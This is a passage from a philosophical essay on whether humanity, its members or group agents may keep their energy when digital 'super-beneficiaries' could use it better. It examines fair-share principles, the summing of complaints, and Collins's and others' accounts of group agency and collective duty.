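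This difference also defeats Liam Murphy's proposal to limit each person's duty to a fair share. On his principle, nobody has to give more than she would if everyone did their part. In the famine, if only a thousand of the hundred million potential donors are willing to pay, each still owes just $10, even though a great many people will starve. Murphy thinks asking for more would be unfair. As Collins explains it, the people who comply would have to give up what they care about only because others refuse to do their share.

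Murphy's principle is controversial even among humans. Suppose two bystanders see two children drowning. One bystander walks away, and the other rescues one child. Under full compliance the rescuer would have had only one child to save, so the principle seems to let her leave the second to drown. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the principle.

Full compliance may itself demand everything of humanity. If each human does her part by giving until a further gift would do more harm than good, and there are always more digital minds to benefit, her fair share could be all the energy she has. Collins notices something similar about oil companies. Treating one fairly relative to the others may mean requiring all of them to change what they do, so fairness does not guarantee that any of them can carry on as before. If all of humanity keeps its energy, Murphy's principle doesn't excuse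 anyone either, because it protects people who do their part from having to make up for those who don't, and nobody has done her part.

Someone might try to save the principle by counting digital minds among those who have to comply with it. They would be moral agents too, and perhaps they would owe it to everyone else not to multiply without limit. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would then restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. If digital minds followed a similar rule, the number of claimants would stop growing and each human's fair share might become finite. That share could still be very large, because existing minds could use more energy to run faster or live longer.

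### Whether people's complaints can be summed

Suppose that digital minds ask humanity for half of its energy, and humanity replies that this is too much. In a 2019 argument that Collins reports, the philosopher Brian Berkey denies that this reply can be understood as the sum of eight billion people's complaints, because a collective is not a subject of experience. When a woman objects that a duty is too demanding, she means something that she would have to live through. Many small inconveniences do not add up to a great sacrifice if no individual has to make one. If everyone on Earth lost one hour of heating, the total would be more than 900,000 years without heating, but nobody would be cold for more than an hour.

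This seems right about the heating. But nobody would experience the sum of the digital minds' gains either, and a defender of humanity may wonder why those gains should be added together when human losses are not. Consequentialists can answer that human losses do count towards the total that decides which outcome is better. Berkey denies that these losses also add up to a single complaint that humanity has against bringing about the better outcome. Without such a complaint, humanity has no summed loss to multiply by M.

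The defender can also avoid adding people's complaints together. Each of eight billion people can decide whether she has to give up her own energy by comparing her loss, c, with what digital minds would gain from her contribution, b. If b is no more than M × c for each person, each may refuse. Berkey's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a single permission for humanity than to eight billion separate ones. But this defence requires each contribution to produce its own benefit. If digital minds would gain nothing until everyone contributed, as with the power station, no one would have a separate benefit to compare with her loss.

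Another proposal is that a group may refuse if the duty would be too burdensome for even one member. According to Collins, Berkey rejects this too, because no individual's complaint will ever be in proportion to the good a collective can do. In the notation above, the comparison is now between N × b and M × c, so humanity's position gets worse as its population grows. With a million people and the ratio from the energy example, one person's lost month would have to justify forgoing 120 million months of digital life. Collins points out that this argument fails against an absolute floor. Someone who believes in a floor or a cap can hold that one ruined life is too much, whatever the benefit.

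Collins reports that *When Are Collective Obligations Too Demanding?* (Pinkert 2018) analyses complaints by collectives that are equivalent to complaints by individuals, and accepts that there might be others that are not. If humanity's complaint is equivalent to its members' complaints, how a plan distributes the losses matters a great deal. A plan that deprived a million people of food could be too demanding, while one that took some luxuries from everybody might not be, even if both released the same amount of energy. Humanity could then refuse the plan that causes hunger and still have a duty to adopt the other.

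Collins thinks that members' burdens may cancel a group's duty, but she does not think this makes the duty too demanding for the group. An organisation whose only goal is justice might exhaust its members, who would like some leisure, without setting back any of its own aims. She compares their exhaustion to a burden on third parties. If keeping a promise to a friend would cause a stranger great suffering, the stranger's suffering may release the person who made the promise, even if keeping it would not have been hard on her.

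On this view, humanity could not apply the multiplier to the losses of individual humans, because a prerogative gives extra weight only to an agent's own losses. If individual humans are third parties to the group that decides, their losses count at their ordinary weight, and in the energy example 120 months of digital life outweigh one month of human life. Some other principle, such as a ban on seriously harming one person to benefit others, might still protect them, but it would restrict what the group may do to people rather than allow the group to favour itself.

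### One strong claim or many weaker ones

Mathers accuses Shulman and Bostrom of conflating two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans. One mind's claim can outweigh a human's, or many weaker claims can do so together. A being is a super-beneficiary because it uses resources efficiently, yet the first reason they give for expecting such beings is that digital minds can reproduce quickly. Large numbers are a reason to think that digital minds will eventually enjoy most of the well-being in the world, but they are no evidence that digital minds, individually or as a group, make better use of a kilowatt-hour than humans do.

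This makes no difference under the summed test, where only the total counts, but it matters a great deal to anyone who compares claims person by person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon judged moral principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, and he did not allow people to reject a principle because of how many of them it would burden. Parfit (2017) objects with a case in which doctors can give one person twenty more years of life or give each of a thousand others five more years. The single patient has a stronger claim than any one of the thousand. Parfit thinks that the thousand could still reasonably reject a principle that favoured her, because together they would lose 5,000 years.

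The energy example gives different results under the two methods. The energy that would sustain a woman for her remaining forty years (480 months) could instead provide 4,800 years of digital life, which people could divide in different ways. The table gives the smallest multiplier that would let her keep the energy, assuming that a faster mind uses proportionally more energy.

| Use of the energy | Gain to each digital mind | Smallest M, person by person | Smallest M, summed |
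|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 minds run for a year each | 1 year | None needed, as her loss is larger | 120 |
| 10 minds run for 480 years each | 480 years | 12 | 120 |
| One fast mind gets all the experience | 4,800 subjective years | 120 | 120 |

Comparing claims person by person protects her completely against a crowd of minds that would each gain a year, much less against ten minds that would each gain 480 years, and not at all against the single fast mind. The number of humans makes no difference, because each comparison is between one human and one digital mind. A few very efficient super-beneficiaries could therefore be a more serious challenge for humanity than an enormous population of ordinary digital minds.

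Digital minds may have more at stake than extra years of life. Mathers guesses that super-beneficiaries will seldom face death or great suffering if humans decline to help them, which would make their claims weaker. But Shulman and Bostrom describe a future in which economic pressure could lead people to erase obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. A mind might then be psychologically mature and capable of a very long life, but die soon after its creation unless someone paid to keep it running. Its claim could be as strong as that of a human who needed the same energy to survive.

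Mathers also mentions, without endorsing it, an argument that theories like Scanlon's demand as much giving as utilitarianism does. Repeated decisions are one way this might happen. Suppose the woman with forty years to live decides about one month's energy at a time, and each month's energy would give ten digital minds a year each. Every time, she would lose one month and each of them would gain twelve, so she loses every comparison unless her claim has a multiplier of at least 12. After 480 decisions she has given up all forty years, and 4,800 minds have had a year each. This is the same outcome as in the first row of the table, where her claim was stronger than anyone else's. Person-by-person comparison protects her there only if it weighs everything she would lose over her life, rather than each month separately.

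## Whether a group agent can hold a permission of its own

A university can borrow money, apologise, and owe its students an education long after everyone who founded it has died. If it can have duties, it might also be entitled to object that a duty is too demanding. Humanity's permission to keep its resources could then belong to humanity as a single agent, and would not have to be derived from eight billion individual permissions. Most philosophers who write about organised groups accept that they have duties. Philosophers disagree about whether these groups can also object that their duties are too demanding, and Stephanie Collins has come close to arguing both sides.

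### What makes a group an agent

A group agent is an organised group whose decision procedure gives it something like beliefs, aims and decisions distinct from its members'. Christian List and Philip Pettit give the best-known account in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. States, companies, churches and charities are the usual examples. The passengers on a bus are not a group agent, because they have no procedure for turning their separate opinions into a decision that they are committed to carrying out.

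On this account, a belief or an aim is whatever functions as one. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, describe an agent as having something that works like desires and something that works like beliefs about its surroundings, which together lead it to decisions. A bank that aims at profit and expects house prices to fall will lend less, and its aim and expectation explain that decision whether or not the bank feels anything.

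The decision procedure can be a vote, a director's orders or informal bargaining. Collins requires that members are broadly committed to accepting its results, and that it combines their views in a way that none of them uses when deciding for herself. Members must carry out at least some of the decisions, and what they do in their roles counts as the group's action. The procedure must also aim at consistency, so that when a new decision conflicts with an old one, the group revises one of them.

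Such a group can decide something that every member opposes. Suppose three trustees run a power station. They agree that the trust should supply digital minds if and only if the minds have welfare, the grid can spare the power and the supply is lawful. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Do the minds have welfare? | Can the grid spare the power? | Is the supply lawful? | Should the trust supply them? |
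|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second trustee | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third trustee | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trust, by majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each trustee would refuse to supply the power, but a majority votes for each condition, so a trust that abides by its votes has to supply it. Compromise can have a similar effect. In an example from Collins, every curator at a gallery wants to show older art, but each prefers a different kind, so they settle on contemporary art. The gallery may then have good reason to keep showing contemporary art for years, although nobody who works there would have chosen it.

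This gap between a group and its members makes it worth considering whether the group can hold a permission separate from theirs. A group with aims of its own might lose something that no member loses, whereas if its aims were only its members' aims, its complaints would be theirs too.

### The argument for parity

Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that being a group makes an agent's obligations neither more nor less demanding. They argue that groups can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals: to keep promises, avoid harm, help those in need, make up for past wrongs, give up the benefits of injustice and show partiality to those closest to them. Even states can have obligations of partiality. Australia and New Zealand fought together in two world wars and share much of their history, so they seem to owe each other help after a natural disaster even when the United States is better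 placed to give it.

Collins and Lawford-Smith reject two arguments for treating groups differently from individuals. The first is that morality must be less demanding for groups because people set them up for a purpose. A church exists for worship, so it would be strange to tell it to give up worship in order to fight climate change. They reply that individuals also have purposes that organise their lives, such as bringing up a child, and that groups can change theirs, as states do when they move from central planning to free markets. The second argument is that morality can be more demanding for groups because a group itself feels no despair when it abandons its purpose. They reply that some individuals would feel none either, and that the members of a group often would. Many people would be deeply upset if their football team changed its fundamental aims, let alone their church.

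If this is right, then since a person may refuse to give up the projects that organise her life, a group agent with such projects may refuse too. But the reply about feelings doesn't establish this, because it shows only that groups don't lack feelings by definition. If every actual group does lack them, and a lost project matters only to someone who can feel the loss, no actual group has the permission. The supporters' despair doesn't help either, since it is already a loss to the supporters, and counting it again as the team's loss needs a further argument.

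Collins and Lawford-Smith also discuss people who are "hit twice" by the same kind of duty. Suppose a woman gives to charity until she reaches the limit of what anyone could reasonably ask of her, and then her government taxes her to pay for foreign aid. They deny that her private duties always come first. If the government's project is urgent enough, she should pay the tax and give less privately. But if duties that deserve priority have already taken every member to their limit, the group either has no further duty or has an excuse for not fulfilling it. Members' limits can therefore restrict what a group must do even if the group has no limit of its own.

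### Burdens on members and burdens on the group

In her 2020 article, Collins argues that group agents have no demandingness complaints of their own. She starts with three cases in which they seem to have one. Peter Singer thinks that an art gallery need not give its income to the poor, because its founders set it up for something else. A small family-owned petrol station might go out of business if it switched to sustainable energy. Sweden might weaken its sense of political community if it gave the vote to foreigners affected by its laws. In each case people are inclined to object that the requirement would be too demanding, and Collins asks whether that complaint could belong to the gallery, the business or the state itself.

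Collins first considers the idea that a duty is too demanding for a group whenever it is too demanding for its members. Her example of the justice organisation that exhausts its members is meant to show that burdens on members are not enough to make a duty too demanding for the group. An obvious objection is that exhausted campaigners campaign badly, so the organisation has a reason to care about their rest. She answers that it would then care about rest only as a means to justice, which would still leave unexplained why its pursuit of justice deserves protection from further demands.

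Treating the members as outsiders can also seem odd, since they make up the organisation and impose the work on themselves. Collins replies with the philosopher Carol Rovane's idea that one human life can contain several points of view. When a campaigner spends Sunday writing leaflets, she acts from the organisation's point of view. The work burdens her private life, which includes her wish to spend Sunday with her children.

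Burdens on members are not necessary either. Suppose no Swede cared any longer whether foreigners could vote, or what would follow if they could. Sweden as a state might still aim to preserve its sense of community, and a duty to extend the vote would frustrate that aim without burdening any Swede.

The example of the justice organisation works because its aims are narrow. A state whose basic aims include keeping its citizens alive cannot treat their deaths as a burden on outsiders, as the organisation can. Collins would answer that this aim also needs a justification before it can block a duty. That is fair, but her example then leaves open whether members' burdens can become the group's when the group exists for their sake. The Swedish example supports a stronger conclusion than she needs at this stage. If no Swede minds the change, it is hard to see what would be regrettable about it,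 which suggests that a group's frustrated aims have little moral weight of their own.

### Whether a group's projects deserve protection

The alternative is to look at the group's own preferences. Collins calls a preference deep if the group has held it for a long time, bases many other preferences on it and treats it as one of its most important. It must also be morally permissible in other respects, so a club's racist preferences get no protection. A gallery's preference for displaying art might qualify. Collins concludes that none of the standard defences of an individual's projects would also protect a group's deep preferences.

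Cullity's defence derives people's permission to pursue their projects from other people's duties to help with them. According to Collins, people do not judge that anyone has such duties towards groups. The law may require technology companies to share code, but it does so because sharing benefits the economy or the public. An employer may have to help an employee raise her child by granting parental leave. Cullity's argument would then, at most, permit the employer to pursue a similar project, which a company cannot do because it cannot have children.

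Some cases seem to show that people can have a duty to help an organisation with its project. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, imagine a successful lawyer who grew up in an orphanage after her parents died. The orphanage is now short of money and asks for her help. She seems to owe it something, even if all the staff who looked after her have left. But she owes this out of gratitude, so a stranger would not have the same duty. A stranger who could save the orphanage with one telephone call probably ought to make it, but for the sake of the children who live there. Collins's claim therefore survives in a narrower form, that people rarely think they must help an organisation simply because it has a project.

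Murphy's fair-share principle does not protect groups either. Collins reports that nearly everyone who writes about group agents believes that only individuals matter for their own sake, so asking more of a gallery than of a person would not wrong the gallery. Treating similar groups differently may still be unfair, as when a funding body holds one university to higher standards than another. But all galleries, like all oil companies, could fairly face the same heavy demand.

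Scheffler and Williams offer a more promising basis for a group's permission. Neither made feelings central to his argument, and a group agent has plans, commitments and a standpoint from which it assesses events. Collins objects that this standpoint originates outside the group. The people who establish a group give it a procedure for forming its aims, and the group has no say because it does not exist yet. The procedure is "thrust upon the collective from the outside", even if members maintain it afterwards. Parents influence a child heavily, but they cannot install a procedure that determines what she will care about. Collins concludes that individuals have fuller agency over their projects than groups do, and that Scheffler and Williams meant to protect this fuller agency.

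On her view, groups can have duties despite these limits. A duty requires only that its bearer can take moral reasons into account when making decisions, and a board of directors can do that by following a procedure that someone else designed. But groups do not have enough agency to complain that their duties are too demanding.

### Groups without founders and minds with designers

The argument about origins fits a company with articles of incorporation better than a group that grew gradually. Britain's Parliament, Crown and courts acquired their present powers over centuries, not at a founding meeting, and people who already held office under the old arrangements made many of the changes. Collins could reply that at some point people who were not yet a group agent must have started to act as one. But a child's ability to make decisions also begins with things she did not choose, such as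 her genes and her first language. On Collins's account, the child is different because her agency develops through her interaction with her surroundings and nobody could impose the result in advance, but both of these seem true of Britain too.

Even groups with founders can come to have aims their founders did not give them. Collins herself notes that decision procedures almost always include rules for changing them and that most groups can change their aims. Collins and Lawford-Smith earlier described such changes as genuine choices by the group, and added that individuals choose their deepest aims less freely than people like to think. *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) goes further and argues that a firm can give itself principles without being conscious. A country that has rewritten most of its constitution has probably contributed as much to its present aims as many adults have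 to theirs.

The argument has a stranger consequence for digital minds. Suppose engineers specify a mind's decision procedure, make it care most about classifying beetles, and switch it on as a mature agent. They have imposed that procedure more thoroughly than any founder could impose one on a company. By Collins's reasoning, the mind would have no prerogative under Scheffler's or Williams's argument. It might have to give up this project, and perhaps its existence, whenever that would do more good, however much it suffered.

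Other digital minds would keep their prerogatives. An emulation of a human brain would have aims that began to form in somebody's childhood. If engineers trained a mind on large amounts of data but could not determine what it would come to care about, it would also resemble a child more than a company. Two digital minds could therefore have identical projects and feelings, but only one would be permitted to protect its projects, because the other's designers had planned it more precisely.

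This is hard to believe. If parents could engineer a daughter to love the piano, most people would think she was as free as any other pianist to practise when she could do more good elsewhere. Scheffler's rationale doesn't refer to where a person's concerns come from, and she cares about her music out of proportion to its impartial value, just as other people care about their projects.

Even if Collins were right about designed minds, humans would gain little in a conflict over their own energy. A mind without a prerogative would still have welfare, and its potential gains would count as much as before. It would lose only the permission to keep its own resources when someone else could use them better. Denying a prerogative to the gallery while granting one to the mind that loves beetles requires a difference between them other than design, and the most obvious candidate is that the mind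 can suffer.

### Whether a loss must be felt

Collins reports that Brian Berkey, Kendy Hess and Avia Pasternak have argued that projects matter only if whoever has them is conscious, and that this rules out groups. Hess, in *If You Tickle Us* (2013), accepts that corporations are moral agents but denies that they are persons. She traces people's rights to their vulnerability to painful and pleasant experiences. If nobody could feel hunger or humiliation, she argues, it would not really matter whether anyone respected people's property or listened to their opinions. A corporation has no experiences, even if its beliefs and aims fit together rationally.

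This explains the Swedish example well. When a gallery closes, the curators grieve and visitors lose a place to go. Once we have counted these losses, there seems to be no further loss to the gallery itself. The argument also works better for designed minds, because a mind that suffers when it loses its work has a complaint no matter who designed it.

Ordinary opinion about what people owe to organisations supports the same conclusion. Lovett and Riedener imagine a lawyer for Standard Oil begging a court not to break up the company because it has a right to life, and Goldman Sachs applying for the right to vote. Both requests seem absurd, but they would deserve serious consideration if being a rational agent were enough for full moral status. If breaking up Standard Oil does not seriously wrong the company, then it presumably has no strong complaint when morality requires it to break itself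 up.

It is harder to deny groups moral standing for lacking consciousness if one thinks that a digital mind might matter morally without it. *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?* (2025) argues that sentience is not necessary for moral standing and that corporations have it because of their intelligence and related preferences. Someone who counts the preferences of an unconscious digital mind but ignores those of an oil company has to identify some other difference between them. Even if groups have moral standing, that would not be enough to give humanity a prerogative, because standing only means that a group's interests count along with everyone else's, while a prerogative requires a reason to give them extra weight.

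The argument also assumes that groups feel nothing. Collins has since questioned this in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, which argues that a group can have emotions that its members feel on its behalf. For the emotion to count as the group's, a member must feel it within her role, because of her role and while performing it, and she must adopt the group's point of view. Suppose a university falls in the international rankings, and a lecturer who privately doesn't care about rankings feels humiliated as a member of its staff. Collins attributes this humiliation to the university. She concludes that groups have a few rights of their own, perhaps including a right that others do not gratuitously cause them such emotions, but she doubts that they have a right to vote.

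Collins does not apply this view to demandingness, but it weakens the consciousness argument. If the curators grieve in their official roles when their gallery closes, the grief may be the gallery's own, and the gallery would then have a felt loss to complain about. This would not make the total loss larger. Collins accepts that there is only one feeling, which occurs in one person, so if we credit it to the gallery, we cannot count it again for the curator.

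The view also leaves out the losses that matter most in a conflict over energy. Collins says that a member's hunger is usually not the group's, because roles do not normally require people to be hungry. She doubts that even a hunger strike would change this, since hunger is a mere feeling and does not include any of the group's beliefs or aims. If a government gave its power stations to digital minds, its ministers might feel humiliation on its behalf, but the citizens' cold and hunger would not be the government's. A permission based on a group's emotions would therefore protect the government from humiliation better than it protected the citizens from cold and hunger.

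Lovett and Riedener explain the importance of organisations without attributing feelings or claims to them. They propose that individuals have an interest in taking part in successful group activity, and that respecting this interest means treating organisations, in some ways, as if they had claims. For example, a violinist loses something when her orchestra disbands, even if she can play equally well at home.

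Such a loss can strengthen her individual permission. Suppose that by giving up her energy, she would lose 10 units of comfort and digital minds would gain 1,200 units. With a multiplier of 100, she has to give, because 100 × 10 is 1,000, which is less than 1,200. If her contribution would also end the orchestra, taking another 5 units from her, she may refuse, because 100 × 15 is 1,500. The orchestra's value to her changes the result, but the permission is still hers. This seems a better explanation of why people resist losing their institutions than a complaint that belongs to the institution itself.

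### Inability in place of excessive burden

If groups have no complaints of their own, Collins has to explain why the gallery, the petrol station and Sweden seemed to have them. She says people confuse a duty that is too demanding for a group with one the group cannot fulfil. A group can act only on what its decision procedure can handle, and it may be temporarily unable to stop pursuing some ends. If having an obligation implies being able to fulfil it, a group has no obligation to do what its constitution rules out.

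Collins thinks that most groups can become able to do things they cannot do now, although a large organisation may take years to change. Friends in a basketball team that decides everything by consensus cannot, as a team, start knitting blankets this afternoon, but over the following weeks they could agree to give up basketball and take up knitting. A group's inability to do something now does not cancel its duty to do it if the action would still be worthwhile later and the group can start preparing for it now. A gallery whose statutes forbid donations to the poor may be unable to give away this month's income, but its trustees could start trying to change the statutes.

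Collins applies the same reasoning to ExxonMobil. The company has moved into biofuels, and even into wind and solar power, which suggests to Collins that its lasting purpose may be to supply energy and that oil is only one way of doing so. If so, it could give up selling oil without ceasing to be what it is, and it could have a duty to move entirely into sustainable energy, which would require it to start changing now. She compares a group that uses its current habits as an excuse to a racist colleague. He cannot shed his prejudices overnight, but nobody thinks that this releases him from the duty to get rid of them.

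Permanent inability is rare, and it would not necessarily settle the matter. If the mafia could not stop being criminal, its members might have to sabotage it and the police might have to destroy it. If it could dissolve itself, Collins thinks people should demand that it do so in the long term, although few duties, if any, could demand more of an agent.

Being unable to make a sacrifice gives a group agent less than a prerogative would. Suppose a constitution reserves public energy for human citizens. Parliament cannot give the energy to digital minds this week, but if the digital minds will still need it in five years, parliament may have to begin work on an amendment. Its inability excuses the delay but does not permit it to refuse. A prerogative would also leave an agent free to make the sacrifice anyway, and an agent that is unable to make it lacks that freedom.

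One difficulty is that a duty to change a group's most basic purpose may be a duty to end the group. Collins admits that the basketball team might "kill" itself by turning to knitting, leaving the same people as members of a new group. A person seldom has a moral duty to end their own life, but a group can end without anybody dying. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, and its citizens went on living in two new states. A duty to end a state can be acceptable when a duty to end its citizens' lives is not, so people who fear for human survival need an argument about the citizens.

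### What remains for the people inside the group

On Collins's view, members' suffering can still cancel a group's duty because it counts as harm to third parties, but harm to the institution itself can't. If a plan to supply digital minds would starve a country's citizens, their deaths count against the plan. But the government can't refuse on its own behalf if the plan would only merge two ministries or use up a surplus that nobody needs.

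The protection is also weaker than a prerogative because it gives the citizens' losses no extra weight. Collins does not specify how bad the effects on others must be before a duty dissolves, and digital minds who would go without energy are also third parties.

A duty that the group owes to its members would strengthen the citizens' position. Collins and Lawford-Smith think a club may have to put its members' interests before other people's, because membership can be valuable in itself. A state might similarly owe its citizens extra concern. It would then have a duty to keep enough energy for them. Unlike a permission, this duty would not allow the state to generously give that energy away.

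The citizens can also appeal to their own prerogatives. A group acts only through individuals, and some plans would need the cooperation of the people who would bear the cost. If a government asked every farmer to hand over the grain that her family needed to survive, each farmer would be permitted to refuse. If everyone whose help a plan requires may refuse, it is hard to see how the group could be obliged to carry it out. These individual permissions protect human survival without giving the group a permission of its own.

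A government does not always need the cooperation of those who would suffer. A few engineers could cut off a city's electricity from a control room hundreds of miles away. They would lose nothing themselves, so their own prerogatives would give them no grounds to refuse. If they ought to refuse, it is because of what they would be doing to the city's residents.

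## Whether humanity is the kind of group that could hold one

Even if states and companies could object that a duty is too demanding, humanity could raise the same objection only if it were also a group agent. It has no parliament, constitution or treasurer, and no institution that could answer a request for half its energy on its behalf.

If humanity is too disorganised to hold a collective permission, it may also be too disorganised to have the duty that the permission would release it from. In that case people would not need the permission.

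### Collectives, coalitions and combinations

In her 2019 book *Group Duties*, which she summarises in *Precis of Group Duties*, Collins sorts groups into three kinds. A collective, such as a university, has a common decision procedure that can take moral considerations into account. A coalition, such as liberals, has no such procedure, but its members share a goal, are disposed to work together towards it, and know this about one another. A combination is any other collection of agents, and Collins gives humankind as an example.

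Humanity counts as a mere combination even though Collins sets a low standard for collectives. A collective need not last more than a few minutes, so four strangers sharing a taxi might qualify while they settle the route. But the world's eight billion people have never committed to accepting the results of any shared procedure. The United Nations has procedures, but its members are states, and most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

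Humanity does not seem to be a coalition, though it may come close, since nearly everyone presumably wants human beings to survive. Some people would happily leave the world to digital minds, and newborn babies have no view on the matter. People who campaign together to keep energy for humans could form a coalition, but they would be only a part of humanity.

Collins argues that neither coalitions nor combinations can have duties, because only something that can make decisions can have a duty. She also argues that fulfilling a duty earns moral credit, and that an act earns such credit only if the reasons that justify it also explain it. Suppose everyone on Earth switches off the lights on the same night, some to save money and others because they are tired, and the spare electricity keeps a million digital minds running. Humanity earns no moral credit for this, because nobody switched off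 the lights to help the digital minds.

The same reasoning seems to apply to prerogatives. Someone who has a prerogative can choose whether to make a sacrifice, but a group that can't make decisions can't make that choice. If billions of people separately keep their energy, humanity as a group has not declined to give it.

### Duties without a group agent

Philosophers nevertheless often assign duties to large unorganised groups. Lawford-Smith mentions Martha Nussbaum, who holds that humanity must provide everyone with certain capabilities, and Singer and Cullity, who assign the affluent as a group the main duty to address poverty.

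In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Bill Wringe defends such claims without treating humanity as an agent. If everyone has a right to enough food, it seems that someone must have a duty to provide it, but perhaps no individual or institution can. Wringe proposes that the duty then falls on humanity. One objection is that a duty must guide somebody's deliberation. Wringe replies that the person it guides need not be the one who has it. If small children have to be quiet in a theatre, for example, their parents must see to it. Similarly, one might think that the German people in 1945 had a duty to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice, although no individual could do so and no collective agent existed to do it for them. Individual Germans would then have had a duty to help create a state with a just legal system.

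On this view, humanity could have a duty to supply digital minds with energy, and each person would have to help fulfil it. In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2013) rejects the comparison with the theatre. She argues that parents can have a duty to teach their children respect, but not a duty that somebody else be quiet.

Another objection is that humanity cannot do anything, because only agents can try to do things. In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe replies with the case of a sinking boat. The crew can reach land if they carry only the passengers who cannot swim. No swimmer can save the boat by jumping out alone, and the swimmers have no time to set up a decision procedure. If all the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown, the swimmers can't plead that they were unable to save the others. They could have done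 so together without becoming a group agent.

Even if this reply succeeds, it gives little support to a collective permission. Wringe's global duty affects what happens only through the people who have to act on it, and each of them can appeal to her own prerogative if doing her part would be too great a sacrifice.

### Duties that people hold together

Schwenkenbecher accepts that small groups can have joint duties. In her example, five passers-by come across a car crash. Two secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None of them could have saved the driver alone, so the duty belongs to them together. A group can have such a duty only if its members can form a common goal and judge whether the others will do their share. She concludes that humanity as a whole can't do this, although some smaller groups may. But she regards this as an empirical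 limit, so better communication might change it.

In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson connect joint duties with a way of reasoning. In their example, two children are trapped in one room of a burning building and a third is in another. Agnetha has time to reach only one room, but a rescue will succeed only if Benny brings his fire extinguisher to the same room, and they can't communicate. If each asks what they individually ought to do, the answer is to go wherever the other goes. Neither can conclude from this that they should save two children rather than one.

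Agnetha might treat Benny's choice as a coin toss. Choosing the room with two children would then save an expected 0.5 × 2 = 1 child, and choosing the other room only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. But Benny can do the same calculation, so she should expect him to choose the room with two children, which contradicts her assumption that his choice is a coin toss. Blomberg and Petersson conclude that Agnetha and Benny each have to ask, "What ought we to do?" They argue that people have an obligation together only if each can see the situation from the group's point of view and deliberate about what the group ought to do.

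They are somewhat sceptical about extending such accounts to very large groups. In any case, people who could give energy to digital minds do not face Agnetha's problem. Each contribution does good on its own, so someone who asks only what she herself ought to do still gets an answer. Also, on Blomberg and Petersson's account, people can have an obligation together without any of them having an obligation to contribute. So even if humanity ought to supply digital minds with energy, it would not follow that any human ought to contribute.

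Digital minds might still address their claim to all humans at once. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, considers whether a loosely structured group, which has no decision procedure but can do things its members could not do in isolation, can be answerable to such a claim. For the group to be answerable, its members must jointly be able to sympathise with others, act on their sympathy, and judge their own conduct through feelings such as guilt. Their relations to one another must be essential to these abilities. A billion people who each read about a digital mind and feel sorry for it do not meet this condition, because each could have felt the same way if nobody else had read about it.

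*Distributing Collective Obligation* goes further and counts some unorganised groups as agents because they can succeed by trying. Such a group tries to do something when its members act on their readiness to do their part if others do theirs. It argues that the group can have an obligation if its members ought to be ready in this way and their readiness makes it likely enough that the group will act. This is plausible for ten people beside a river, but much less so for eight billion people in some two hundred countries.

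### Control over a group's aims

De Haan (2023), in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, argues that a group without a decision procedure cannot have duties, even if its shared goal makes it an agent. On his view, anyone who has duties must be able to revise their aims in light of new evidence, and nobody else can have the power to block those revisions arbitrarily. He imagines John, who notices that his boat is leaking oil and wants to cancel his trip. A neuroscientist has put a device in John's brain that can stop him from changing any of his plans. Whether John does the right thing is then up to the neuroscientist, so it would be unfair to hold John to moral duties even if the neuroscientist never interfered.

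A group held together only by its goal has a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 of 1,500 rioters decide to stop and clean up the mess. The mob has not changed its aim, because the 1,000 have left it and the other 500 are now the mob. Any sizeable minority can therefore prevent such a group from changing course. A decision procedure removes this power, because members agree to accept new aims they didn't choose themselves.

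De Haan includes humanity among the unorganised groups that cannot have duties, but his example of the mob doesn't apply to it directly. If five billion people gave up their energy and three billion refused, all eight billion would still be human. The more basic problem is that humanity has no aims of its own to revise.

De Haan's condition also seems to depend more on consent than on control. A treaty organisation that gives every state a veto may find it as hard to change course as the mob does. But the states agreed to the veto, so using it does not count as arbitrary interference by his standard.

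### If humanity has no duty either

If Collins and de Haan are right, humanity has no duty to maximise impartial welfare, so it does not need a prerogative to release it from one. It does no wrong by keeping its resources, but only because it is not a moral agent and so cannot do wrong.

This symmetry holds only if duties and permissions require the same kind of agency, and they may not. Collins thinks states and companies have duties but no complaints of their own about how demanding those duties are. Someone who combined her view of complaints with Wringe's view of duties could hold that humanity has duties but no permission to refuse them. De Haan thinks a group without duties can be responsible for a collective wrong if its members violate their own duties. So humanity might be responsible for the deaths of digital minds even though it had no duty to save them.

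Utilitarians do not need to assign a duty to humanity, because their theory applies to each person, company and state, and together these control nearly everything humanity has. Suppose individuals control 20 of every 100 units of energy, companies 50 and states 30. Individuals can appeal to their own prerogatives to protect their 20 units. If Collins is right about complaints, companies and states can refuse to give up the other 80 only because the loss would harm people, such as a power company's customers, and those harms get no extra weight.

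People also have duties as members of groups. According to Collins, claims about what humankind ought to do imply that each person ought to respond to what others are doing, with the aim of bringing about the outcome. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Group Duties* explains that this applies when no other group is better able to meet the moral demand. A wealthy state often will be better able, and Collins (2019), in *Beyond individualism*, argues that citizens have duties derived from their state's duties. A citizen might therefore have a duty to vote for sharing energy.

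Her own prerogative gives her little protection when she votes. Suppose that 1,000 people are voting on whether they should all give up a month's energy, and hers is the deciding vote. As in the earlier illustration, each person would lose one month of life, and each contribution would give digital minds 120 months. If the multiplier M is 200, she may refuse to give on her own, because 120 is less than 200 × 1. But if she votes against the proposal, digital minds miss out on 120,000 months while her 999 neighbours keep 999, a net loss to others of 119,001 months. The month she saves for herself can justify a loss to them of only 200, so she has to vote in favour. This holds even if her vote has only a small chance of being decisive, because that reduces her expected loss and everyone else's in the same proportion.

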